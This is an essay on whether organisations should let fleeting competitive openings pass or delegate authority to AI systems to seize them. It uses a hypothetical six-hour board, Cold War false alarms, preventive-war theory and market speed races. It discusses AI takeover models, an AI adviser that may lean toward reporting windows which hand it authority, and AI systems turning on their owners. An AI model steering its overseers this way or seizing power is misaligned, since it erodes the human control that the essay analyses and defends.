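# Letting Fast Windows Pass Instead of Delegating to AI to Seize Them

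## Brief openings among rival AI systems and the choice they force

Companies, armed forces and governments increasingly use AI systems to compete with one another, and these systems work far faster than the people in charge of them. An opportunity may therefore appear and vanish before anyone responsible has decided what to do about it. One response is to give an AI system the authority to act alone. Another is forgoing, which means deciding beforehand to let such opportunities pass. People who work on AI governance and on military command disagree about which is worse.

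### Why AI systems compete, and what some people hope from it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. When agents have different owners or aims, a gain for one can be a loss for another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "conflict" to describe agents with different goals failing to cooperate. They note that better training does not remove the problem, because two agents may each do exactly what their owners want and still clash when the owners' interests diverge. At the time of writing, groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also expected agents that act autonomously to have an advantage over systems that wait for a human.

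In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome, in which several extremely capable AI systems shape the future, to a unipolar one, in which a single system does. They suppose that any new system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system prevails, there is a one in ten chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share them, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, much as small states do. They also warn that people could end up as civilian casualties of a long conflict between AI systems.

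The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds a reason that bears more directly on mistakes. A single central system is a single point of failure, and the one organisation behind it will probably test it for deception less thoroughly than a whole field of competitors would. Rivals look for each other's faults, and each fault that comes to light is a chance to correct something. (The same essay concedes that a world of rivals may be permanently unstable, with each of them a possible source of a takeover attempt.)

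This hope depends on people being able to use the chance while it lasts, a condition that neither work examines. A government or a company board can study and respond to a rival's fault that stays exposed for a month, but only another AI system can do so if the fault is exposed for ten minutes. In that case, the friendly tenth in the thought experiment would protect people by acting for them without asking, which is already a form of delegation.

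### Fast windows and decision time

Decision time is how long the responsible people need to learn of a matter, check it, agree and give an order. A fast window is an opening to gain or protect something that closes sooner than that. Whether an opening is a fast window therefore depends on who has to decide. A twenty-minute opening is a fast window for a cabinet, though an air traffic controller would have ample time to act.

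Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a small model that helps to show where such openings come from. A leading AI system needs a certain time to prepare and carry out an attack, meaning any act that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. The rival starts later, by some lag, and then needs time to build a defence. The leader prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time.

When the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader is almost certain to prevail. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, its chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. The leader's opening lasts for the lag plus the defence time, minus the attack time, which is 57 units in the first example.

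The model leaves out human intervention, but it is easy to add. If the leader has to wait for people to decide, their decision time is added to the left-hand side, and the leader loses its opening if they take longer than the opening lasts. If the defender has to wait, the decision time is added to the right-hand side, and the attacker's opening grows by the same amount.

Openings would more often be shorter than the time needed to decide if technology accelerated while human thought, conversation and learning hardly did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this can happen, and illustrates it by imagining the history of the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to settle his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the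 real negotiations, believed that even a twenty-four-hour limit would have led to a different and much riskier course. Such acceleration would resemble a century of ordinary technological change during which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

This is an illustration, not a measurement, so it tells us little about how many openings will be short in any given field. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a mechanism that tends to shorten them. Once some participants decide by algorithm, everyone is expected to respond faster, and the rest adopt more algorithms to keep up. This happened some time ago in financial markets, where high-frequency trading firms now compete over fractions of a second.

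### A hypothetical case: the six-hour board

In a hypothetical case, two rival AI systems, owned by competing organisations, buy computing capacity in the same market. One of them also advises its owner's human board. At 02:00 the adviser reports that the rival system is restarting and has released a large block of capacity, which will go to whoever claims it by 02:20. A claim takes several thousand linked bids. No human team could place them in time, so only the adviser could use the opening.

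The board needs six hours to decide and issue an order: an hour to reach and brief the members, three hours to check the report against sources other than the adviser, ninety minutes to agree, and half an hour to write and send the order. The earliest considered order would go out at 08:00, five hours and forty minutes after the opening closes. To meet the deadline with the same care, the board would have to work eighteen times faster.

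It has four possible responses.

The board can forgo the opening. The adviser then records what it saw and places no bids, and the board reviews the record in the morning. This is a choice rather than an oversight because the board knew such openings would occur and decided beforehand to let them close.

One option is to delegate this one case, which means giving an AI system authority to act without approval of the particular act. Here the chair, reached at 02:04, tells the adviser to use its own judgement about this block of capacity until 02:20, when the authority lapses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. It calls for stricter limits where nobody can undo the result, as with a financial trade, and the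 adviser's bids would be such a case. Confining the authority to one night limits how often the adviser can act, but not how much a single act can commit the board to.

*Standing authority* is delegated power that covers all cases of a kind. The board might resolve in March that the adviser may claim any capacity below a certain price, at any hour, so that nobody would need to be called at 02:00. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (Shinde 2026, Lowy Institute) retells a military version from the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, who imagines the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous American ships that enforce the blockade and fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the line. In theory, announcing this in advance deters the Soviet captains, because it puts the burden of starting a war on them. But Moscow might think the warning was a bluff, and a technical fault alone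 could cause a ship to fire.

*The chair can issue a delayed order that the board can recall.* The chair orders the claim at 02:04, to take effect at 02:18 unless a member cancels it. Nuclear bombers offered a similar option, since they could take off on warning and still turn back. The members have fourteen minutes to object, which may be enough to catch a gross error, such as a bid for the wrong block. The full checking takes three hours, and the opening would close before it was finished. The arrangement works much better where the claim itself is reversible, for instance if the market lets buyers return capacity within a day, because the board can then act inside the window and decide properly afterwards.

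### When advice becomes delegation

There seems to be a fifth possibility, in which the adviser only recommends and the board approves, so the board formally delegates nothing. But at 02:10 the members have ten minutes to decide, they know of the opening only from the adviser, and they have only the adviser's estimate of its value and the adviser's plan for using it. They can approve or refuse, but they have no way to check whether approving is right.

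Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, counts this as handing over the decision. His term, decision-handoff, covers both AI systems that decide autonomously and those that decide in effect, because a human who is technically "in the loop" does whatever the AI recommends in practice. In his fictional example, set in 2028, a human oversight committee formally commands an AI system that has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee approves the treaty because each of its past objections ended with the system patiently explaining why the members were wrong and the members agreeing. An everyday example is a programmer who presses a key to accept every suggestion that is not obviously insane.

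Research on human oversight suggests that a board would take on this role fairly easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies of approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It also reports an anchoring effect, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view. In the hypothetical case, the adviser's recommendation is the first thing any member sees. Much of this evidence concerns programmers and chatbot users, and a board that meets rarely and for high stakes might be more alert, but it would also have less time. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes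 the result in military command as deference in place of judgement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that overwhelmed reviewers inside AI companies either rubber-stamp the work or pass the reviewing to more AI agents.

A workable test of a board's approval is whether the board could have discovered in time that the advice was wrong. If it could not, its approval adds no information. Nor can it judge each case on its merits, because it has only the adviser's account of them. If it habitually says yes, it has granted the adviser standing authority without voting on it, and if it habitually says no, it is letting the windows pass. In both cases it would do better to choose the policy openly, at a time when it has six hours to deliberate.

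### The two positions

The strongest brief argument for forgoing an opening is that it is better to accept a loss one can recover from than to risk the means of recovery. When an opening closes before anyone can check it, nobody can tell a good use of it from a disastrous one. An organisation that lets it pass loses whatever it offered. Delegating puts retained control at risk, meaning people's practical ability to set aims, refuse, correct and take authority back. An organisation that keeps this control can recover from a missed opening and from most of its other mistakes. Without it, even a string of successes depends on the AI system continuing to do what its owners would have wanted.

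No single author makes the full case for letting fast windows pass instead of delegating to AI to seize them. Its parts come from work on nuclear command, financial markets and AI governance, and its nearest advocates each hold only some of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave the major decisions of an accelerated period to future AI systems, yet they also want governments to remove obstacles to using such systems. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026), a US Army War College article, asks commanders to become "architects of restraint" who set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts. These measures limit the machine's standing authority in advance, but it still acts inside the window. Shinde values the human ability to step back from the precipice but doesn't propose a rule for when to do so. Owen, a former British intelligence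 officer, comes closest in spirit. *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* argues that the technological race is not worth its risks, but it objects to the pace of technology as a whole.

The concession argument against letting fast windows pass holds that whoever refuses to delegate leaves the outcome to the fastest delegators. One side's restraint does not close the window for the other. If the rival organisation has given its system standing authority, it may take any opening the board lets pass, and an attack has longer to succeed if the response must wait for a human. According to the argument, the board keeps full control of its own system, but that system matters less and less. AI systems acting without human approval still settle the outcome, and the board's refusal only ensures that its own system is not among them.

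This position, or at least its premises, has more open supporters. The US Department of War (2026) made a version of it policy in January, when it told its commanders that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. The essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* assumes that people would hand over decisions mainly because they feared having too little time against a rival laboratory or a rogue AI system. *Could a company overpower nations* warns that a lead of a few months, which means little among today's top AI companies, could become a large gap in capability once AI greatly accelerates AI research.

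Kokotajlo does not fully belong to either camp. He expects powerful organisations to trust AI systems too early, while the systems could still turn on them, and also to keep a human in the loop long after that human mostly slows things down. They would then suffer the drawbacks of both approaches. He is not confident in this forecast, and he grants that keeping a human in the loop for such a period might make sense. A trustworthy AI system, one that would never deceive its owners or seize power, can still have aims or an appetite for risk that differ from theirs. He compares it to an honest chief executive who leads a charity somewhere its board never meant to go.

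Both positions, as stated, take for granted that there was an opening at 02:00. The six-hour board has only the adviser's word for that.

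## Checking whether a reported window is real and decisive

Before the board can weigh what the 02:00 opening is worth, it has to know what kind of opening it is. Five questions cover most of this:

1. Is the opening real?
2. Who reports it, and does that source gain authority if people believe it?
3. Will it recur?
4. Would missing it change the final outcome, or only the next step?
5. Can anyone undo the act?

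The rival system may not be restarting. The adviser may have misread a price feed, or the rival may have released the block of capacity as bait, so that it can buy elsewhere while the board's money is tied up. Bait works best against a bidder with standing authority, because the rival can predict how such a bidder will respond.

The AI adviser that reports a window is the only source of evidence for it, and would also receive the authority to act on it. Even a perfectly honest adviser may lean towards seeing windows if its training rewarded it for gaining capacity. A second AI system could check the report in seconds, but the check is worth little unless that system uses different data and has nothing to gain from confirming the window.

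If the rival restarts every month, the board can study tonight's opening and decide what to do before the next one. A single block of capacity probably affects only the next step, as long as the board can still buy capacity elsewhere next month at a somewhat higher price. That would change if the block let the rival corner the market permanently. The board may be able to return the capacity to the market within a day, but the rival will still have learned how fast and how high the adviser bids.

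The board can answer most of these questions in advance, for a whole class of windows at once. It has to wait until a particular window is reported to check whether that window is real, but often the answer won't matter. If the window will recur or changes only the next step, the board can usually let it pass whether or not it is real. The hard case is a rare and decisive window that calls for an irreversible act, because that is when the board most needs to know whether the report is true and is least likely to be able to find out.

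### Two false warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The screens had been showing data from a simulated attack that had got into the live warning system.

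On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

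A country that planned to fire its missiles before the incoming ones landed (launch under attack) seemed to have only minutes to respond to either report. Both reports were wrong, so there was no need to act at once.

A machine can compare satellite and radar data faster than any officer, which is a fair argument for delegation in a case like 1979, when a direct comparison exposed the mistake. Petrov's best reason for doubting the report, however, was that it did not fit his idea of what a real attack would look like. Engineers could program that check too, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

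### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Neither superpower ever fired a nuclear missile at the other, so every Cold War warning of such an attack was false. Bad sensors were only part of the reason. When an event is rare enough, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(real | report) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of nights with a real opening, h is the chance that the adviser reports a real one, and f is the chance that it reports one on a night with none.

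Suppose a real opening occurs on one night in a hundred, and the adviser catches 95 per cent of them but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other nights. Over 10,000 nights, it reports 95 of the 100 real openings and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900 nights. Only 95 of its 590 reports, or about 16 per cent, are true, even though it is right on 95 per cent of nights.

If a second source with the same error rates but independent errors confirmed the report, the figure would rise to about 78 per cent. If both sources read the same price feed, they would largely make the same errors, and the figure would hardly change. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one night in a thousand would raise the figure to about 91 per cent without a second source.

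The result also depends heavily on rarity. If real openings came on one night in five, about 83 per cent of the original adviser's reports would be true. So the reports that most deserve belief concern frequent openings, and those are the ones where a single miss usually matters least, because another will be along soon. (A long run of misses is a different matter.)

The board can learn the adviser's error rate by letting openings pass and reviewing them in the morning, when it can usually establish whether the block existed. The adviser in the example reports about every seventeen nights, so fifty reviews would take more than two years. Letting the adviser act in the meantime would make the record harder to interpret, because its bids would change the market.

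### What closing windows do to states

Scholars of international relations have studied windows for decades, but the windows they study last much longer than twenty minutes. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, puts the limit at roughly three years and describes leaders as believing it is "now or never". Shifts in strength, alliances and offensive doctrines also exist in peacetime, and Paul argues that they lead to war chiefly when leaders feel that time is running out.

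In *Causes of War*, Van Evera describes a window as a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. He argues that the declining state may decide to fight early, on the reasoning that Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up as "better now than later". Even if it does not want war, it takes more risks in diplomacy, because war now looks less bad than war after its decline. It distrusts agreements that it will soon be too weak to enforce. It also hurries, so it misses its own mistakes and possible settlements.

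Van Evera tests the theory on three cases. Japan in 1941 had a brief naval lead in the Pacific and, after the American embargo of July, oil for two years at most. In October the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five more days on study. At their conferences, Japan's leaders seem never to have seriously discussed whether they could win a war against a country with ten times Japan's industrial power. Germany hid its aims while it was weak in the early 1930s and attacked once it had rearmed. Military opportunity explains its wars in the west better than Hitler's ideology, which called for expansion in the east. The United States more than tripled its defence spending between 1950 and 1954 and took a harder line from Berlin to Korea as its strength grew, but it did not start a war.

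These cases are good evidence that believing in a window changes what leaders do, but the belief has often been wrong. Van Evera concludes that windows "have been far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality". Many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that began them, including Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967 are among the exceptions. Leaders have also acted on bad information, as when Russia mobilised in 1914 partly because of false or exaggerated reports that Germany was already mobilising.

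That failure rate does not apply directly to the six-hour board, because surprise attacks often fail in the long run by turning neutral countries against the attacker and rousing the victim, and a bid for computing capacity need not do either. The haste is still relevant, though. Japan's leaders had weeks and still declined to check the most important fact, so a longer window does not guarantee that anyone will check.

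An error about a window can also survive years of expert study. In the 1970s American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was gaining the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike and survive the exchange that followed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these estimates with Soviet archives and found that the analysts had substantially overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and the documents strongly suggest that the Soviet Union never tried to build one that could. Belief in the window nevertheless helped bring about the American arms build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

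### Do states jump?

Van Evera chose cases in which leaders saw large windows, so his cases are useful for learning what such a belief does but are poor evidence of how often states act on it. Richard Ned Lebow addressed that question directly in *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), and Van Evera places him among the somewhat sceptical. Germany's history gives some grounds for doubt. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced revolution at home, which made it a far easier target than in 1914, but Germany did not attack.

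Lebow did not deny the pressure. In an earlier book on international crises, he found that fear of decline did much to motivate the states that provoked several of them. The disagreement is about how often this pressure leads to war rather than risky diplomacy. Van Evera concedes that the American case counts against the theory on this point, since a medium-sized window led the United States to risk war but not to begin one. A similar dispute concerns wars begun to forestall an attack that seems imminent. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three such wars among 67 since 1815 and concluded that they almost never happen. Van Evera replies that a cause of three major wars in 180 years deserves some fear.

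### When striking early is rational

A state may have reason to strike early even when its beliefs are accurate. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so some bargain should always leave both better off than fighting. Shifting power can prevent such a bargain because the rising state cannot commit to keeping it. It may sincerely offer generous terms today, but both sides know that it will gain by demanding more once it is stronger.

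In Fearon's model the rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ in every later period. War costs the declining state c. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a state gives to each period compared with the one before. The declining state does better to attack at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

For example, suppose full control of whatever is in dispute is worth 1 per period, with δ = 0.9 and c = 2. If the rising state's chance of victory is about to go from 30 to 70 per cent, the declining state can expect 5 from attacking and at most 1.9 from keeping the peace. If the chance is only going from 30 to 32 per cent, peace can be worth up to 5.3, so a bargain is possible. The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked.

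In Fearon's model, both sides know exactly how far power will shift, so the window is real by assumption. Fearon shows what can follow from a real window, while Van Evera's evidence suggests that leaders seldom face one large enough to exploit. These claims are compatible, but Fearon and Van Evera disagree about 1914. Fearon doubts that preventive reasoning produced the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Van Evera considers "now or never" arguments central, and perhaps necessary, to Germany's decision to launch the crisis.

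Under the model, a missed opening is decisive for the board if it shifts the balance greatly and permanently, and if the rival could not credibly promise to leave the board a tolerable share afterwards. Losing a block of capacity that the board can replace next month is not decisive, even if the adviser's report is accurate.

### The war the United States did not start

From 1945 until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards. The idea of attacking before the Soviet Union caught up became widespread. According to Gentile, leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Bertrand Russell, Winston Churchill and others reasoned that Hitler's Germany should have faced a preventive war, and that Stalin's Soviet Union should face one while the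 American monopoly lasted. Advocates expected that waiting would lead either to a war in which both sides used atomic bombs or to a Soviet Union strong enough to dictate terms.

Senior American officials raised the idea of preventive war. In a speech in August 1950, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned it. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a message to his Secretary of State whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment. Late in 1954 his administration rejected preventive war in its basic security policy.

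The window closed. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and reached rough parity by the 1970s. Neither the great war nor the dictated peace happened, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

The American atomic monopoly was real, but it may never have been decisive. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe.

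This case is only weak evidence that letting a window close is safe. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons. Nobody can rerun the Cold War, and the false warnings of 1979 and 1983 suggest that luck may have played a part in its peaceful end. If letting the window close had carried an even chance of nuclear catastrophe, the world would still have escaped half the time, so its escape favours a perfectly safe policy over the dangerous one by only two to one.

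The circumstances also made restraint unusually easy. Van Evera notes that American leaders expected their superiority to give way to parity, not inferiority, so they had little fear for their country's independence. Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death, and allies would have disapproved of an attack. Above all, American officials had nine years to argue about whether the window was real and what it was worth, while the board has until 02:20.

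## Estimating what a missed window costs

The board needs some idea of how much it loses if it lets 02:20 go by. Nobody has measured such losses for rival AI systems, but economists have measured them in markets, where fast and slow parties have dealt with each other for years. Missing a window there can mean forgoing a gain or failing to protect what one already has. On a stock exchange both can be at stake at once, because an offer that one firm is too slow to withdraw is a bargain for another firm quick enough to take it.

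### Latency arbitrage in London

Some trading firms earn their living by quoting prices. They offer to sell a share for slightly more than it is worth and to buy it for slightly less, and they keep the difference. Latency arbitrage means trading against such a quote just after public news has made it out of date. It works like this:

1. A firm offers to sell a share at £10.01 when the share is worth £10.00.
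2. The price of something closely related jumps, such as a stock index future in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.05. Every firm with a good data feed learns this at almost the same moment.
3. The quoting firm sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
4. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival, rather than in batches. If a buyer's message comes first, the buyer gains four pence a share at the quoting firm's expense.
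5. Everyone else receives an error message, because the offer has gone.

All the racers have the same information, so speed alone decides who wins.

Researchers long could not see these races because ordinary market data omits failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which the British financial regulator had requested under its legal powers. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the country's 350 largest listed companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. The paper defines a race as a case where at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a response to the first.

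The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the later message win. The races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and 22 per cent of the trading in these shares, by value, happened in that time.

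The average prize for winning a race was only about £2, and even at the 90th percentile it was only about £7. In a little over a fifth of races, the winner lost money because the price a second later had moved too little to cover the cost of the trade.

To find the cost to the market as a whole, Aquilina and colleagues divided the daily profit from races by the value of all trading. The result was 0.42 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. On £1 million of trades, the cost is therefore

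£1,000,000 × 0.000042 = £42.

The estimate ranges from £20 to £74, depending on how strictly a race is defined. Investors pay this through slightly worse prices, like a small tax. A household saving for retirement would hardly notice it, but across the world's stock markets it adds up to roughly $5 billion a year.

A firm that could race but chose to stay out would instead lose its share of the prizes. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of the races in FTSE 100 shares. Those races were worth about £106,000 a day in total, so the firm took about £22,000 a day if its wins were of average value. It had to pay for its speed out of this, and firms in this business buy microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. The cost of staying out is therefore the missed prizes minus what the firm would have spent on speed.

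### How slow firms stay in business

A slow firm that quotes prices is in a worse position than one that stays away. In the model behind the London study, it loses every race in which its quote is caught, because its message to cancel always arrives too late. It survives by charging for the risk. It widens the gap between its buying and selling prices until its income from ordinary investors covers what it loses to the racers:

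ordinary trades × income per trade = price jumps × loss per jump.

Suppose a slow firm trades with 100 ordinary investors an hour and earns a penny from each. Ten times an hour, news moves the price and a faster firm takes ten pence from the slow one. The slow firm earns 100 pence an hour and loses 100 pence, so it breaks even.

Suppose there are five equally fast firms. None of them has a reason to undercut the slow firm and take its business. A fast firm that quotes prices earns 100 pence but still loses four races in five, which costs it 80 pence and leaves 20. If it only raced, it would win a fifth of the 100 pence in prizes, which is also 20. Fast and slow firms can therefore quote the same price.

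The London data fit this fairly well. Firms outside the fastest six supplied 58 per cent of the quotes that racers took, so slowness had not driven them out. They tried to cancel in only about 8 per cent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35 per cent for the fastest six. Yet when a race did catch a quote, the slower firms lost an average of 1.9 basis points, close to the 1.7 lost by the fastest. Both groups made a small profit outside races, but this was slightly less than their race losses when Aquilina and colleagues valued each trade ten seconds later. When they valued trades after a second or less, quoting was slightly profitable overall.

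Charging for slowness works because customers cover the cost of missed openings. The six-hour board has no such customers, so it has to budget for that cost itself.

### Slower shops with higher prices

Online shopping moves slowly enough for some firms to reprice once a week. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied detailed price records from five large American online retailers. Some could change a price within the hour, while others did so daily or weekly, and the faster retailers responded automatically to their rivals. For the same products, prices were about 10 per cent higher at the retailer that repriced daily than at the fastest one, and about 30 per cent higher at those that repriced weekly.

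In Brown and MacKay's model, a slower firm can earn more than it would if both firms moved at the same speed. So the slow retailers were not necessarily losing, even though they charged more and could not respond when a faster shop undercut them.

A small model of two petrol stations shows why. It comes from *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies a real petrol retailer. The stations stand at opposite ends of a road, and 800 drivers live evenly spaced along it. Each driver buys one litre from whichever station is cheaper once the trip is included. Suppose driving the whole road costs 32 cents.

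If both stations set their prices at the same time, each charges 32 cents above its own cost, serves 400 drivers and earns $128. Neither can earn more by changing its price if the other keeps its price the same.

Now suppose one station must set its price first and cannot change it for a while, and the other can respond. The slow station knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will cut too, so a cut would bring in few extra drivers. It therefore charges more, 48 cents above cost. The fast station earns most by going only a little lower, to 40 cents above cost, rather than starting a price war. The slow station keeps 300 drivers and earns $144. The fast one serves 500 and earns $200.

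Both stations earn more than the $128 they made at equal speed, because their customers pay higher prices. The faster station earns $200 and the slower one $144, so each would prefer to be the faster one. The faster station gains more because it sets its price last, when it already knows how far it needs to undercut. In the model, a slow firm that catches up with its rival therefore earns less, even before subtracting the cost of the equipment. MacKay and Brown pointed out in a letter to the British competition authority that a fast algorithm looks competitive because its owner charges less than its rivals, although it may raise prices at every firm.

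This result depends on how rivals respond to prices. When one shop charges more, its rival's best response is usually to charge more as well, so restraint on one side encourages restraint on the other. But in a contest for a block of computing capacity, if the board holds back, the rival's best response is to take the block.

Five retailers are also a small sample, and they may differ in delivery, reputation and costs as well as in speed. A better test would slow one firm down and leave its rivals alone, and an Australian court case did almost exactly that.

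### A petrol retailer that lost its fast data

Until 2016 the five main petrol retailers in Melbourne subscribed to a service called Informed Sources, which showed each of them the others' prices every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers could not see the data. In 2014 the Australian competition regulator took the service and the retailers to court because it believed they were using the data to coordinate price rises. Under the settlement, the retailer Coles left the service in April 2016 and could no longer follow the others' prices closely. The service then sent people to record the prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations once a day, and passed these to the four remaining subscribers.

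Byrne and colleagues found that Coles's margin over the wholesale price rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents, an increase of around half in both cases, although the regulator had expected lower prices. Coles also changed its prices less often than before and, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), became less likely to respond when a nearby rival changed a price.

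Coles lost a third of its market share, but its average daily profit still rose by 4 per cent because its margin was higher. Its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 per cent. Together, the retailers gained about 33 million Australian dollars a year.

The margin figures are reliable because they come from daily prices at individual stations and published wholesale costs. The profit figures are less certain because Byrne and colleagues had no sales records for individual stations, so they estimated sales with a model of where drivers buy petrol. Still, all these changes are in the direction the two-station model predicts, including the smaller gain for the slow firm.

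Whether Coles lost by becoming slow depends on whether its profit is compared with where it started or with its rivals' profits. If every retailer had started with a profit of 100, Coles would have ended with 104 and its rivals with between 138 and 177. A shareholder who cares only about dividends would have no complaint, but a company that expects its rivals to use their profits against it would have fallen behind. Rival AI developers and armed forces usually judge their position relative to each other.

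### Speed with lasting commitment

In the models so far, the fast firm makes its best response to each price its rival sets. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines what happens when the fast firm can also commit to a rule for a long time. The fast firm chooses one price for itself and another for its rival. It keeps its own price steady as long as the rival charges the price chosen for it, and undercuts the rival at once if it charges anything else.

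The rule needs both speed and commitment. Speed makes the punishment effective, because the rival has no time to profit from a lower price before the fast firm responds. Commitment keeps the fast firm from undercutting the rival once the rival has raised its price. Undercutting could earn the fast firm more in the short run, but a rival that expected it would not raise its price in the first place.

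Brown and MacKay work through an example with two otherwise identical firms. The third row assumes an instant response and complete commitment. "Collusion" means the firms set prices together to maximise their joint profit.

| Situation | Fast firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's price | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no commitment | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
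| Speed alone | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Speed and lasting commitment | 1.93 | 1.21 | 2.15 | 0.76 |
| Collusion (neither firm faster) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With speed alone, the fast firm earns only 0.06 more than its rival. If it can also commit, the gap grows to 0.45. The fast firm then earns 61 per cent more than at equal speed, and more than its share of the profit from collusion, although the rival has agreed to nothing. The rival earns 0.76 in both cases. With commitment, the fast firm leaves the rival only what it could get by disobeying, so the rival earns the same whether or not it complies.

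With complete commitment, the fast firm needs to be able to respond for only about half of each pricing period to earn more than its share of collusive profit. A firm that reprices every 15 minutes can respond for three-quarters of the period when its rival reprices hourly. If the fast firm can respond for less than about 40 per cent of the period, the slow firm earns more.

The slow firm does not have to understand the rule, or even know that it has a rival. Brown and MacKay also consider a firm that tries slightly different prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. A fast algorithm that follows each move can make price cuts look unprofitable, and the slow firm gradually settles on the price that the algorithm's owner wanted. In this version, the algorithm raises the slow firm's price well above the competitive level but cannot push it above the collusive one.

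The petrol case does not confirm these model results, because Coles's rivals undercut it without following any known long-term rule. The results do show what a slow party should look for. A fast rival that merely takes opportunities as they arise may leave the slow party no worse off. A rival is more dangerous if it has given its system lasting instructions to reward or punish the slow party's behaviour. Such instructions are a form of standing authority, so the side that delegates most firmly may also be able to coerce the other.

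### Where markets stop being a guide

The London figure is tempting because it is so precise and so small, but it would be a mistake to carry it over to rival AI systems. The slow firms in that study had already handed their trading to computers. When they tried to cancel a quote and failed, they were usually late by a few thousandths of a second. The study therefore compares fast delegators with slightly slower ones. People who kept the decisions for themselves had mostly left the business by 2015. As late as the 1990s and early 2000s, human beings on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of financial transactions, and machines have since taken over nearly all of this work. Nine weeks of races cannot show what that change cost the people who lost their place. (It also made trading cheaper for investors, so it was hardly a disaster for everyone.)

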